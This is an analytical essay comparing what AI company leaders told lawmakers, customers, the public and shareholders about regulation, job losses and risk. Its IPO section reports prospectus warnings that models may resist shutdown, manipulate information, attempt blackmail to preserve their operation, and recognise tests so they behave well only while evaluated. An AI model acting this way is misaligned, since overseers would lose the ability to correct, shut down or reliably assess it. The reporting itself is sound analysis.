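| Liability after a catastrophe | No clause on the quality of the plan | Courts should consider how good the plan was | Courts would consider it |
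| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | No new agency | No new division, but an existing agency took over some of its powers |
| Cloud computing | Providers had to identify customers making large purchases | No such rule, because federal rules already covered it | Rule remained |
| Safety incidents | Companies had 72 hours to report them | 15 days | Anthropic still thought the deadline too short |
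| Whistleblowers | Protection reached contractors and subcontractors | Employees only, and only for matters related to the safety plan | Anthropic still thought the protection too broad |

Anthropic also wanted to remove criminal penalties. Instead of letting the state order a company to delete a dangerous model, it proposed that the company keep a minimal number of copies under high security.

Anthropic's main reason was that nobody yet knew how to make AI safe, so officials who prescribed a method might prescribe the wrong one. As evidence, it said that Amodei and other leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

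Anthropic wanted the law to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts don't blame the manufacturer, which could not realistically have prevented it. But Anthropic argued that an AI developer can train its system to refuse to help, and so has a duty to look for catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps to prevent it.

Liability is a sensible way to deal with most accidents, but it works less well for the worst ones. A company can't pay out more than it has, and a lawsuit is of little use after a pandemic. Anthropic partly met this objection by letting the state act against an imminent catastrophe, though officials would have to foresee it.

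The July letter is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's Senate testimony, which Anthropic cited there as evidence of the danger. In July 2023 he had asked for tests that a model would have to pass before release. A year later, his company wanted California to let developers decide what goes in their safety plans. A critic such as Samin might count this as another retreat. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, though, because its safety policy was less than a year old when the company wrote the letter, so Amodei had no experience applying it when he testified. He had also told the senators that the science of testing was immature.

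Amodei's timeline is harder to defend. In August, he wrote that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years, and that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three. On those estimates, serious misuse could easily become possible before the prescriptive rules were in place.

Amodei wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. He still worried that the state might use its remaining powers too broadly. Newsom, who could have quoted the letter to justify either signing or vetoing the bill, vetoed it that September.

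### OpenAI's opposition

OpenAI sent its own letter on the same day as Amodei's. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Wiener that the company supported SB 1047's focus on safety but opposed the bill because it believed the federal government should regulate the most capable models. OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that states would compete with them for scarce staff. It warned that a patchwork of state laws would weaken America's lead over China. It also said the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

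Kwon proposed no amendments in his letter. Wiener replied that it "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That isn't quite right, since Kwon objected to having state agencies enforce safety plans, though he didn't say which duties in those plans were too heavy. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers also wrote a letter criticising the company's opposition.

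Preferring federal law to state law is consistent with Altman's 2023 request for a national agency. But OpenAI's preference would be more convincing if it had backed a federal bill with comparable duties. Kwon mentioned three federal bills that the company supported. As he described them, one gave congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research resources, and the third paid for AI education. None of these provisions would require OpenAI to pass a test or write a safety plan, let alone hold a licence.

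Anthropic agreed that, in theory, the federal government might be best placed to handle risks to national security. It supported state action because it doubted Congress would act in time. The two companies therefore disagreed less about who should regulate than about what to do if Congress didn't act. Kwon wrote that he was encouraged by progress in Washington, but he didn't say what should happen if that progress stalled.

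### Altman returns to the Senate

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, opposed government guidance on AI even when it sounded voluntary. Another Republican, Tim Sheehy of Montana, joked that he slept better about killer robots knowing that the witnesses were "behind the wheel".

Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) contrasted Altman's 2023 support for licensing with his new view that prior approval of models would be "disastrous". According to the official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he was answering Cruz, who had asked how harmful it would be to follow the EU and create a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Cruz's question was leading, and it described a broader process than the licensing Altman proposed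 in 2023.

Altman agreed with Cruz rather than pointing out the difference, though a licence is also a form of prior approval. He then talked about restrictions on training data, chip shortages and the danger of losing customers to foreign products. He was nervous about the government setting standards too early. He had similarly let Blumenthal's framing stand in 2023.

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, then asked whether self-regulation was enough. "No. I think some policy is good," Altman said. He added that regulation could easily go too far, and that he had become more afraid of this "as I have learned more about how the world works".

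With this, Altman openly admitted that his views had changed, though he didn't mention licensing. The hearings were two years apart, and the chairman in 2023 wanted new rules, while Cruz, who chaired the 2025 hearing, wanted almost none. Comparing the hearings therefore shows that Altman's position changed, but not how much of the change came from what he had learned and how much from what Cruz wanted to hear. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

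OpenAI's statements about the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are harder to reconcile. In August 2024, Kwon named NIST among the federal agencies best able to manage the gravest risks. Less than nine months later, Senator Maria Cantwell asked the witnesses whether they needed NIST to support developing standards. "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," Altman said, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). The other three witnesses, from Microsoft and two companies that supply computing power, all said yes.

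Altman's and Kwon's statements don't contradict each other, because an agency can be the best place to do a job even if the job isn't strictly necessary. But OpenAI had opposed California's bill because it said the federal government should do the work, and when a senator asked Altman about one modest part of that work, he was less enthusiastic than the other witnesses.

### Europe and Washington in 2026

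OpenAI now asks Europe for lighter rules while pointing to its record of accepting existing ones. In a January 2026 policy paper, OpenAI (2026) noted that it was the first American developer to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It also called for simpler regulation and warned that "Europe must not stand in its own way". Because the paper included both OpenAI's record of compliance and its criticism of the rules, European officials could weigh them together. Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, has also asked the EU to "reset and rethink" its approach, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*.

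In the United States, OpenAI has moved back towards supporting stricter rules. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company was pushing for mandatory national AI safety rules. That fits Kwon's 2024 argument that the federal government should regulate the most capable models, but it contrasts sharply with Altman's doubts in 2025 about whether the industry even needed NIST. Two years after SB 1047, OpenAI was still asking for a national law, which suggests that Anthropic was right to worry about how long Congress would take.

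Lehane says a jump in capabilities prompted the rethink, which is believable after the Hugging Face break-in. A less generous explanation is that OpenAI has followed the political mood. It asked for licences in 2023, when senators were alarmed, for room to move quickly in 2025, when they were worried about China, and for binding rules after its agents had frightened people again.

The kind of national law OpenAI would accept could help decide between these explanations. One kind would stop states from regulating AI, which Bores suspects is OpenAI's real aim, while requiring little of developers. Another would require tests that a model might fail and let a regulator block the model's release. Altman asked for something like the second kind in 2023. If OpenAI supports a bill that would let the government delay one of its products, its call for regulation will be much easier to believe.

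## Was job loss a warning to some audiences and a selling point to others?

Amodei warned the public in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In October, he told business customers that they would need as many software engineers as before. Altman's forecasts were vaguer, and they varied more over time than between audiences.

When AI takes over a job, the worker loses an income and the employer saves a wage, so the same forecast can frighten voters and attract customers. In July 2025, Altman told a conference of bankers that an application costing $100,000 to write in 2020 might cost ten cents in 2030, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). A bank that buys a lot of software would save money, but much of the saving would come from programmers' pay.

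### Amodei and the developers

Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, in fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting, and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He wanted companies and government to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming. He also described a future he thought quite possible, in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year, the budget balances "and 20% of people don't have jobs".

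The upper figure in his forecast, 20% unemployment, is more alarming than the lower one, 10%. American unemployment is a little over 4%, so reaching 10% would put about another 6% of the labour force out of work. If that increase came only from AI eliminating half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and nobody who lost one found other work, entry-level white-collar jobs would have to employ about 12% of the labour force today. For unemployment to reach 20% the same way, they would have to employ about 32%, which seems far too high. He is probably assuming for the 20% figure that AI will replace experienced workers too.

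He gave the interview after a day onstage promoting Anthropic's technology at Code with Claude, the company's first conference for software developers. The timing allows an unusually close comparison of the two messages. Sozai's *Code with Claude Opening Keynote* summarizes the keynote as presenting AI as a tool to augment people's creativity and productivity rather than replace them. Asked at the conference when the first billion-dollar company with one human employee would appear, Amodei answered "2026", according to Benzinga's *Jeff Bezos-Backed Anthropic's CEO*.

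That answer describes the same change as the Axios forecast, but from a founder's point of view. A founder who needs no staff keeps the money he would have spent on salaries, and the people he would have hired have to find other jobs. The dates also agree, since 2026 is at the early end of the forecast's one to five years.

The talk of augmenting people is harder to reconcile with the interview. That talk was accurate at the time, because Anthropic's research had found that people mostly used AI to help them do their jobs. But Amodei told Axios that companies would increasingly use AI to do the jobs instead, perhaps within a couple of years. A developer who heard only the keynote would not have heard that prediction. The omission probably misled few people for long, because the interview came out within days and attracted a lot of attention.

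Axios pointed out the irony of Amodei warning about products he had just been promoting. He acknowledged the contradiction but said workers were already slightly better off if companies managed to warn them. He also suggested a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of an AI model would go to the government to redistribute. He noted that this was not in his economic interest, which makes it an odd thing to suggest if the warning was only advertising.

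Axios reported that other leading AI executives, whom it did not name, had privately expressed the same fear. If so, their public silence was a more serious omission than any in Anthropic's keynote.

### As many engineers as before

In October 2025, Amodei told Salesforce's customers at Dreamforce that Claude now wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. He said this usually meant that "you need just as many software engineers", and perhaps more, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

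Whether he was right depends on how much more software people want. If AI does 90% of a job in almost no time, one worker can do what ten used to do. An employer who wants ten times as much work done will still need the same number of workers, but one who wants only twice as much will need a fifth as many.

So Amodei's message to customers depended on demand for software growing about tenfold, while his warning to the public depended on demand for office work in general growing much less. Both could be right, since people may want far more software but not far more legal documents. But in May he had included technology among the professions at risk.

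He kept changing his message over the following months. In November 2025 he told *60 Minutes* that AI threatened the jobs of entry-level consultants, lawyers and financial analysts. In a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*).

In May 2026 Amodei was more cheerful again, at an Anthropic press briefing on financial services with Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. "If you automate 90% of the job," he said, "then everyone does the 10% of the job", and that 10% expands to fill people's time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, connected this to the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century economist, noticed that as steam engines came to need less coal for the same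 work, Britain burned more coal in total. Similarly, cheaper legal advice could create more work for lawyers.

Lichtenberg suggested that Amodei had either updated his view on new evidence or found it politically useful to sound more optimistic. A change of mind doesn't explain the whole sequence well, because in June Amodei argued that significant, lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He would have had to change his mind four times in about a year. A simpler explanation is that he believed both outcomes were possible and stressed the comforting one when speaking to or alongside businesses.

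At the briefing with Dimon, at least, he fairly summarized both sides of his position. He warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause "this big disruption", which matters because the Jevons effect takes time. He also said that companies could do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with what they had.

### Altman and the bankers

Altman had a commercial interest in his audience at the Federal Reserve's conference in July 2025. He told them that financial institutions, including Morgan Stanley and Bank of New York, were among OpenAI's biggest early business customers. Michelle Bowman, the Fed official interviewing him, asked how AI would affect the labour market. He said that "no one knows what happens next", but that entire classes of jobs would disappear and entirely new ones would appear.

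Peter Hooper of Deutsche Bank asked Altman which areas he meant. Altman said some were "totally, totally gone" and gave the example of customer support. He said an AI agent answers at once, needs no phone menu or transfers, and can do everything a company's human agents could do. He also told the audience of bankers that it "does not make mistakes". In the same answer, he predicted that a whole occupation would disappear and recommended the product that would replace it.

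He was much more hopeful about programmers. He thought each might write ten times as much software and earn three times as much, because the world wanted a hundred or even a thousand times more software. On those figures, the world would need 10 to 100 times as many programmers as now. He didn't say so, and probably didn't mean the numbers so literally.

Another audience member asked what kept Altman up at night. He listed three fears: that an enemy would misuse superintelligence before others could defend themselves, that people would lose control of AI, and that society would come to depend on systems it couldn't understand. Unemployment wasn't on the list. He gave the bankers a much clearer answer than he had given Senator Blumenthal in May 2023, when he let the senator interpret his fear for humanity as a fear about jobs.

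### From a painful adjustment to "delighted to be wrong"

In March 2026, shortly after OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round, Altman spoke at an infrastructure conference held by BlackRock, an investment company. He described a future in which people buy intelligence "on a meter", like water or electricity, according to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*.

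He then said capitalism had depended on a balance of power between labour and capital, which would change if it became hard in many jobs "to outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI. He said he was "not a long-term jobs doomer", but he expected the next few years to be "a painful adjustment" and didn't think anyone knew what to do about it. He also said almost every company making layoffs was blaming AI, whether or not AI was the cause.

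His listeners therefore heard the sales pitch and the warning in the same talk. Policymakers and labour leaders attended as well as investors, according to BlackRock's *2026 Infrastructure Summit* (2026), so a speaker could hardly have told the unions one thing and the investors another there.

Eleven weeks later, Altman was much more optimistic at a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and said he was "delighted to be wrong about this". He didn't expect the "jobs apocalypse" that some other AI companies talked about, though he said the risk "still may" be real. He gave no figures, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026).

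Both audiences included many business people, so a difference in audience doesn't explain the change well. Altman attributed it to the evidence and to finding that he didn't want an AI to answer his messages. He also had other reasons to sound cheerful by May, since someone had attacked his house and OpenAI was preparing to file for a share offering.

### Lehane's objection

Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, had called for a change of tone in April. He told the San Francisco Standard that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*). He complained about predictions of "extreme things" that "haven't come to fruition". He also mocked the opposite extreme, in which everyone lives in a beach house and paints watercolours, but he thought the industry's job was to explain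 why AI would be "really good" for people and their families.

As a criticism of Amodei's forecast, this was premature. Amodei had said one to five years, and the first year wasn't up until May.

The criticism also applied to Altman. Five weeks earlier, he had told the BlackRock audience to expect a painful adjustment. Eleven days before Angelo's article, Fortune published Goldman (2026), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*, whose headline refers to Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression.

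OpenAI can say without contradicting itself that AI has not yet destroyed many jobs and that governments should prepare in case it does. But it can't easily call warnings of severe disruption irresponsible while its chief executive is issuing them. Altman eased that tension somewhat in Sydney by moving closer to Lehane's position.

### Anthropic's economist

Anthropic's disagreement is easier to see because both sides published their views. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, its head of economics, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June and had not risen more among workers whose jobs were most exposed to automation by Claude than among others. But Lichtenberg reports that McCrory did see weaker hiring of young people in highly exposed jobs, the group Amodei was most worried about.

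The crisis Amodei described has not happened so far, and unemployment would have to more than double to reach even the bottom of his range. His forecast runs until May 2030, so only its earliest date has clearly proved wrong. The evidence on programmers' jobs fits what he told customers better than what he told the public. Job openings for software engineers on the hiring site Indeed rose by over 18% in a year while overall openings fell by 4.3%, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

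McCrory did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year. That leaves nearly three years in which Amodei could still be right, so both men can believe what they say. A company that wanted one coordinated message about jobs would presumably not have let its economist publish this forecast a month after its chief executive called for wage insurance and universal basic income.

Anthropic's emphasis varied with its audience in May 2026. According to Semafor's *Developers worry about job loss at Anthropic's conference* (2026), many engineers at the company's developer conference wanted to know how close their jobs were to disappearing, and the company pitched its tools with a reassuring comparison to the spreadsheet, which had led to a boom in accounting. Later that month, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a Vatican conference on AI ethics that there was "a real possibility"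 of AI displacing human labour "at very large scale".

### Who benefits from the warning?

Warning voters that they could lose their jobs is poor marketing, because voters are also consumers. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, published in March 2026, cited a poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. Several chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. But Axios argued that the same warnings could appeal to investors and large business customers, because they imply that the technology is immensely powerful and that only a few companies can build it safely. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, said the warnings were partly fundraising. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, said some executives thought the concern was genuine.

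The fundraising theory is more convincing about jobs than about extinction, because investors could profit from AI that might replace paid work but not from the end of the world. Anthropic had already told investors in a 2023 deck that its models could automate large parts of the economy. This doesn't make the warnings insincere. A forecast that millions of people will lose their jobs would attract investors even if the person making it were deeply worried about those people.

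### How many jobs, how soon, and who gains?

| Speaker and audience | How many jobs | How soon | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei to the public, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs; 10–20% unemployment | One to five years | Perhaps everyone through cures and growth, but many people may be unable to contribute economically |
| Amodei to Salesforce's customers, October 2025 | As many software engineers as before, or more | Already true at some companies | Employers, and engineers who get more done |
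| Altman to bankers, July 2025 | Whole classes disappear and others appear; no total | Customer support now; robots begin to affect physical work in three to seven years | Customers and programmers |
| Altman at BlackRock's conference, March 2026 | No total | A painful few years | Capital at labour's expense, then society as a whole |
| Altman to an Australian bank's conference, May 2026 | No "jobs apocalypse"; no total | Fewer losses so far than he had expected | Workers whose jobs depend on human contact |

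Altman's statements to these audiences differ mostly in emphasis. He never gave them a number that he could change from one audience to the next, and he told bankers and investors that jobs would disappear. His forecast became more optimistic in May 2026, but he openly said that he had been wrong.

Amodei's case is more serious because his numbers changed. He told the public that technology jobs were at risk, but told customers that they would need just as many engineers. The difference would have been one of emphasis if he had told both audiences that half of entry-level jobs might go, and called it a tragedy to one and a saving to the other. Both of his statements can be true, because a company could replace its junior engineers with senior ones and keep the same total. But unless he added that junior engineers might be the exception, a manager at Dreamforce could have told a graduate afterward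 that her career was safe. Amodei didn't believe that, so this comes close to a misleading omission.

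## What did shareholders hear when AI companies went public in 2026?

Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is hard to reconcile with the older suspicion that executives alarm lawmakers and reassure investors. But the warning was vaguer than public statements from a month earlier, in which Anthropic's chief executive gave a date and one of its safety researchers gave odds.

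On 1 June, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator. The submission gave it the option of going public after the regulator's review. The draft circulated among investors, and Reuters and other news outlets saw it in late September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. Investors got a second version when Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October.

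Byron Deeter of Bessemer Venture Partners, which has invested in Anthropic, tried to calm the reaction to the leak by telling CNBC that "people are just reacting to a draft", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. Anthropic had a month to soften the draft for a wider audience, but the public version still contained the line about existential risk and the passages about models that resist shutdown.

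### The warnings

Risk factors cover harm to a business and its shareholders, so Anthropic tended to describe dangers to the world together with the harm they could do to the company. For instance, it wrote that it might develop models too quickly to put adequate safety measures in place, which could lead to safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story.

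Anthropic said existential risk would arise if advanced AI lacked enough safeguards and oversight, particularly if someone misused, copied or weaponised it or let it "operate with a high degree of autonomy". But autonomy is much of what Anthropic hopes to sell. In the draft, it described "Powerful AI" that would outdo the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work, control robots and laboratory equipment, and run for weeks with little or no human intervention. A shareholder who read both passages could see that this product would meet one of Anthropic's own conditions for catastrophe. Anthropic would presumably answer that its safeguards are meant to address that risk.

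Anthropic's draft filing also said its models could show "self-preserving behaviors", such as trying to "resist shutdown", hiding or manipulating information, or doing something "resembling blackmail", according to Wang and Soni (2026), *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. The public filing added that the purpose of the blackmail would be to "preserve the model's continued operation or access", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

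Tests might not catch such behaviour. Anthropic told shareholders that models might be learning to recognise tests, and a model that does so can behave well until the test is over. The company called this possibility "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Its chief executive, Amodei, had told senators in 2023 that the science of testing AI was immature. Anthropic also said that some of a model's abilities might go undiscovered until customers were using it. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* noted that the company might then have to withdraw or retrain the model at great expense.

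Anthropic presented recursive self-improvement as both a danger and a commercial necessity. It already uses its models to help build their successors. It warned that one generation could pass a flaw to the next that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that AI might advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Mowshowitz, who reviewed the published filing as thezvi, concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", so that AI builds better AI. He also concluded that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails, so in his view investors should worry about their money in that case and about safety if the plan works.

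The passage on insurance gives a more concrete sense of scale than the one on existential risk. Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than any single insurer, or possibly even the whole insurance industry, could cover. This is a large claim, since insurers routinely cover hurricanes and earthquakes. If the disaster fell short of extinction, shareholders could bear the uninsured losses.

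Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company also listed the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation as risks. In the same prospectus, which few individual users will read, Anthropic said that the effects of regular use on people's mental health and cognitive development "are not yet fully understood". It also called individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude at home persuade their employers to buy it.

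### Counting the pages

News reports often used the length of the risk section as a measure of how worried Anthropic was. The counts differ because reporters saw different versions:

| Document | Pages of risk factors | Pages in total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft, main body (Wang and Soni) | About 80 | 261 | 31% |
| Anthropic's public filing (Boston 25 News) | 93 | 335 | 28% |
| SpaceX's prospectus, main body (Wang and Soni) | About 38 | 277 | 14% |

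The risk section grew between the draft and the public filing, but the rest of the document grew faster. Page totals also depend on where the count stops. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a critical column, counted 318 pages in the public filing, while Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* put it at 400.

Length is a poor measure of candour. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, pointed out to CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Many of Anthropic's were ordinary, such as a shortage of chips, local opposition to data centres and reliance on a few large customers. Readers can also miss a warning in a long document. *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, an article on the Greek financial site newmoney, put Anthropic's at 240,000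 words, or about 16 hours of reading at 250 words a minute.

The filing's warnings were much more unusual than its length. Wang and Soni wrote that few companies, if any, had ever suggested to investors that their technology could cause human extinction. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of the technology industry, told Reuters that companies going public in the dotcom boom "could promise big, safe growth".

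SpaceX's 38 pages had to cover rockets and satellites as well as xAI, so the gap between the two companies on AI may be wider than the table suggests. We can't tell from the page count whether SpaceX mentioned existential risk. That would test whether Musk gave shareholders the warning he had given before, since he had put the chance of "annihilation" by AI at 20% sixteen months before he sold the shares. Wang and Soni compared the two filings and thought Anthropic's warning was nearly unique, which is weak evidence that SpaceX said nothing as stark.

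### Did Anthropic play down the danger?

Mowshowitz thinks it did, "quite a lot". He complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as a mundane problem. He also thinks it understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. In his view, the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

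The grammar supports him. In the sentence quoted by AP, the danger arises if AI systems are "misused, replicated, weaponized", with no mention of who would do these things. In another passage, quoted in the Los Angeles Times column, advanced AI could pose existential risks to society "if not developed and deployed responsibly". Anthropic develops and deploys advanced AI, but a reader could think this refers to terrorists or careless rivals instead. "Could pose" a risk is also a double hedge, since a risk is already something that might not happen.

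Anthropic was more direct about lesser harms. It wrote that "our development of highly advanced models" could make its models more likely to cause harm, and that misaligned systems could "corrupt institutional decision-making". According to Mint, the company warned that AI could evolve beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control". Anthropic said it was trying to reduce the catastrophic and existential risks, but that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful".

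So the charge is right about tone, but too strong if it means that Anthropic concealed the danger. The filing named existential risk, though it was vague about who would be responsible. Some readers may have come away thinking the danger was smaller or more remote than Amodei believes. But they would have had trouble missing the risk, because the press put it in headlines both when the draft leaked and when Anthropic published the filing.

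The other part of his complaint, about the price of safety, is harder to judge. Anthropic told investors that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with their "short-, medium- or long-term financial interests". This warning is broad enough to cover expensive decisions about safety. It allows the company to make such decisions but doesn't commit it to making any.

### Coxon, Hubinger and the odds

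In September, two people at Anthropic had spoken more bluntly than any of these passages. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had joined the company that year because of its reputation for safety. When he quit, he warned that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). The State of AI reported that he also told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

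Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. Semafor called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and wondered how the lawyers would word it, and they used the phrase "could pose".

The difference between "could" and "more than 10%" matters to anyone deciding how worried to be. But Hubinger was giving his own estimate, while a prospectus is a statement by the company. Companies don't usually give probabilities for the risk factors they list, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate the probability of this one.

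Amodei's number is more relevant, because he runs the company. In September 2025 he told an audience in Washington that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Someone who read only the warnings above couldn't tell whether management thought the chance was one in four or one in a million. Professional investors could easily find the figure, but a small shareholder might not know to look for it. The company would have been more candid if it had included the figure and noted that it was one man's guess.

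Anthropic was also less specific with shareholders about timing. According to AP, Amodei warned in September that AI might be only six to 12 months away from being able to direct a swarm of agents to seize the whole internet. Anthropic told shareholders of a similar danger, that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", but gave no date. A date would have been useful because the period Amodei named falls within the first year of ownership for someone buying shares in November.

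The odds of extinction matter less to investors financially than almost any other risk in the filing. If we take Hubinger's figure as exactly 10% and spread the danger evenly over the decade, the chance in any one year is about 1%, and a buyer who cared only about money would want roughly one extra percentage point of return a year to compensate. Mowshowitz observed that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds will perform identically. The same is true of all other investments, and readers of a prospectus need to know how theirs might do worse than others, so a prospectus is a strange place to look for a full account of existential risk.

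### Pacing the frontier

In September Amodei also published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for the industry to slow down so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days later.

At the end of that month, readers of the leaked draft learned that customers' use of Anthropic's products, and therefore its revenue, depends on new models. The company told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development".

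These positions can both be sincere, because the essay describes what all the companies should do together and the prospectus describes what Anthropic will do in the meantime. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within the company, whatever its rivals do. Everything else in the plan depends on what the rest of the industry does. Some analysts told Reuters that no leading company would slow down if that meant giving rivals an advantage.

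Someone who read only the essay's headline might expect Anthropic to release models more slowly, while an investor who read only the prospectus would expect it to keep up the pace. The two documents differ in emphasis but don't contradict each other, because Amodei doesn't seem to have promised in the essay that Anthropic would slow down alone.

On the day of the listing, however, Amodei promised, without waiting for anyone else, to take as long as necessary over safety and not to give in to business pressure. The prospectus shows how expensive that promise could be. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, which it expects in December 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Those payments alone would take more than half of Anthropic's monthly revenue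 in the third quarter, which averaged $5.6 billion ($16.8 billion in total).

Anthropic has similar contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and must pay for most of this capacity whether or not it uses it. A pause in training wouldn't waste all of it, because the same chips can serve existing customers. But if a long pause left Anthropic with outdated models, customers might leave while the company still had to pay for the capacity. This risk gives shareholders reason to doubt that Amodei will keep his promise, though it would also make keeping it more impressive.

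### The return on safety

Anthropic told investors that its safety work was "resource-intensive" and that the returns on it were unclear. It said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. The draft gave no figure for safety spending, according to the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The closest figure is from a separate disclosure in September, in which Anthropic looked at a sample week in July and put safety's share of its research computing at roughly 6%.

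The 6% figure covers only computing power used in one week. That week may not be typical, and the figure excludes salaries, which are probably a large part of the cost of safety research. Shareholders therefore can't tell from it whether Anthropic spends a lot or a little on safety.

Anthropic's funds are limited in the sense that it has already committed them, mostly to making and running more powerful models. At the end of June, it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than nine-tenths of all the money it had ever raised, but it had promised to spend several times that on computing. Estimates of these commitments range from about $450 billion to $800 billion, depending on which contracts they include.

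Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic said it believed that "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI. The company has long told the public and its own staff something similar. In the filing, it also told shareholders that this approach might not be profitable. Lawyers insist on that kind of caution, but it also makes the prospectus more honest than most of Anthropic's other descriptions of this belief.

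### The founders' letter

In a letter included in the prospectus, Anthropic's seven founders wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and that they had started the company largely "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". They asked future shareholders not to see buying the shares as a simple investment. According to newmoney, they also presented their devotion to this mission as a competitive advantage that attracts talented staff.

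In the filing, Anthropic called its mission of developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity the "Company Purpose". The Los Angeles Times columnist counted the phrase 42 times. But Anthropic warned that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", and it listed drifting away from the mission as a risk. Competition, rapid growth or the loss of senior people could cause this. Critics in the AI safety community think Anthropic has already drifted.

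Anthropic wrote that AI could "dramatically improve quality of life", help cure diseases such as cancer and lift poor countries to the living standards of rich ones. It expected AI to change the world economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity or the internet had.

It also told investors that its technology offered "potentially decisive influence over a broad range of human undertakings". This is similar to the unassailable lead described in the 2023 deck, but the published extracts of that deck presented the lead only as an opportunity. Investors in 2026 also read that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that harm society.

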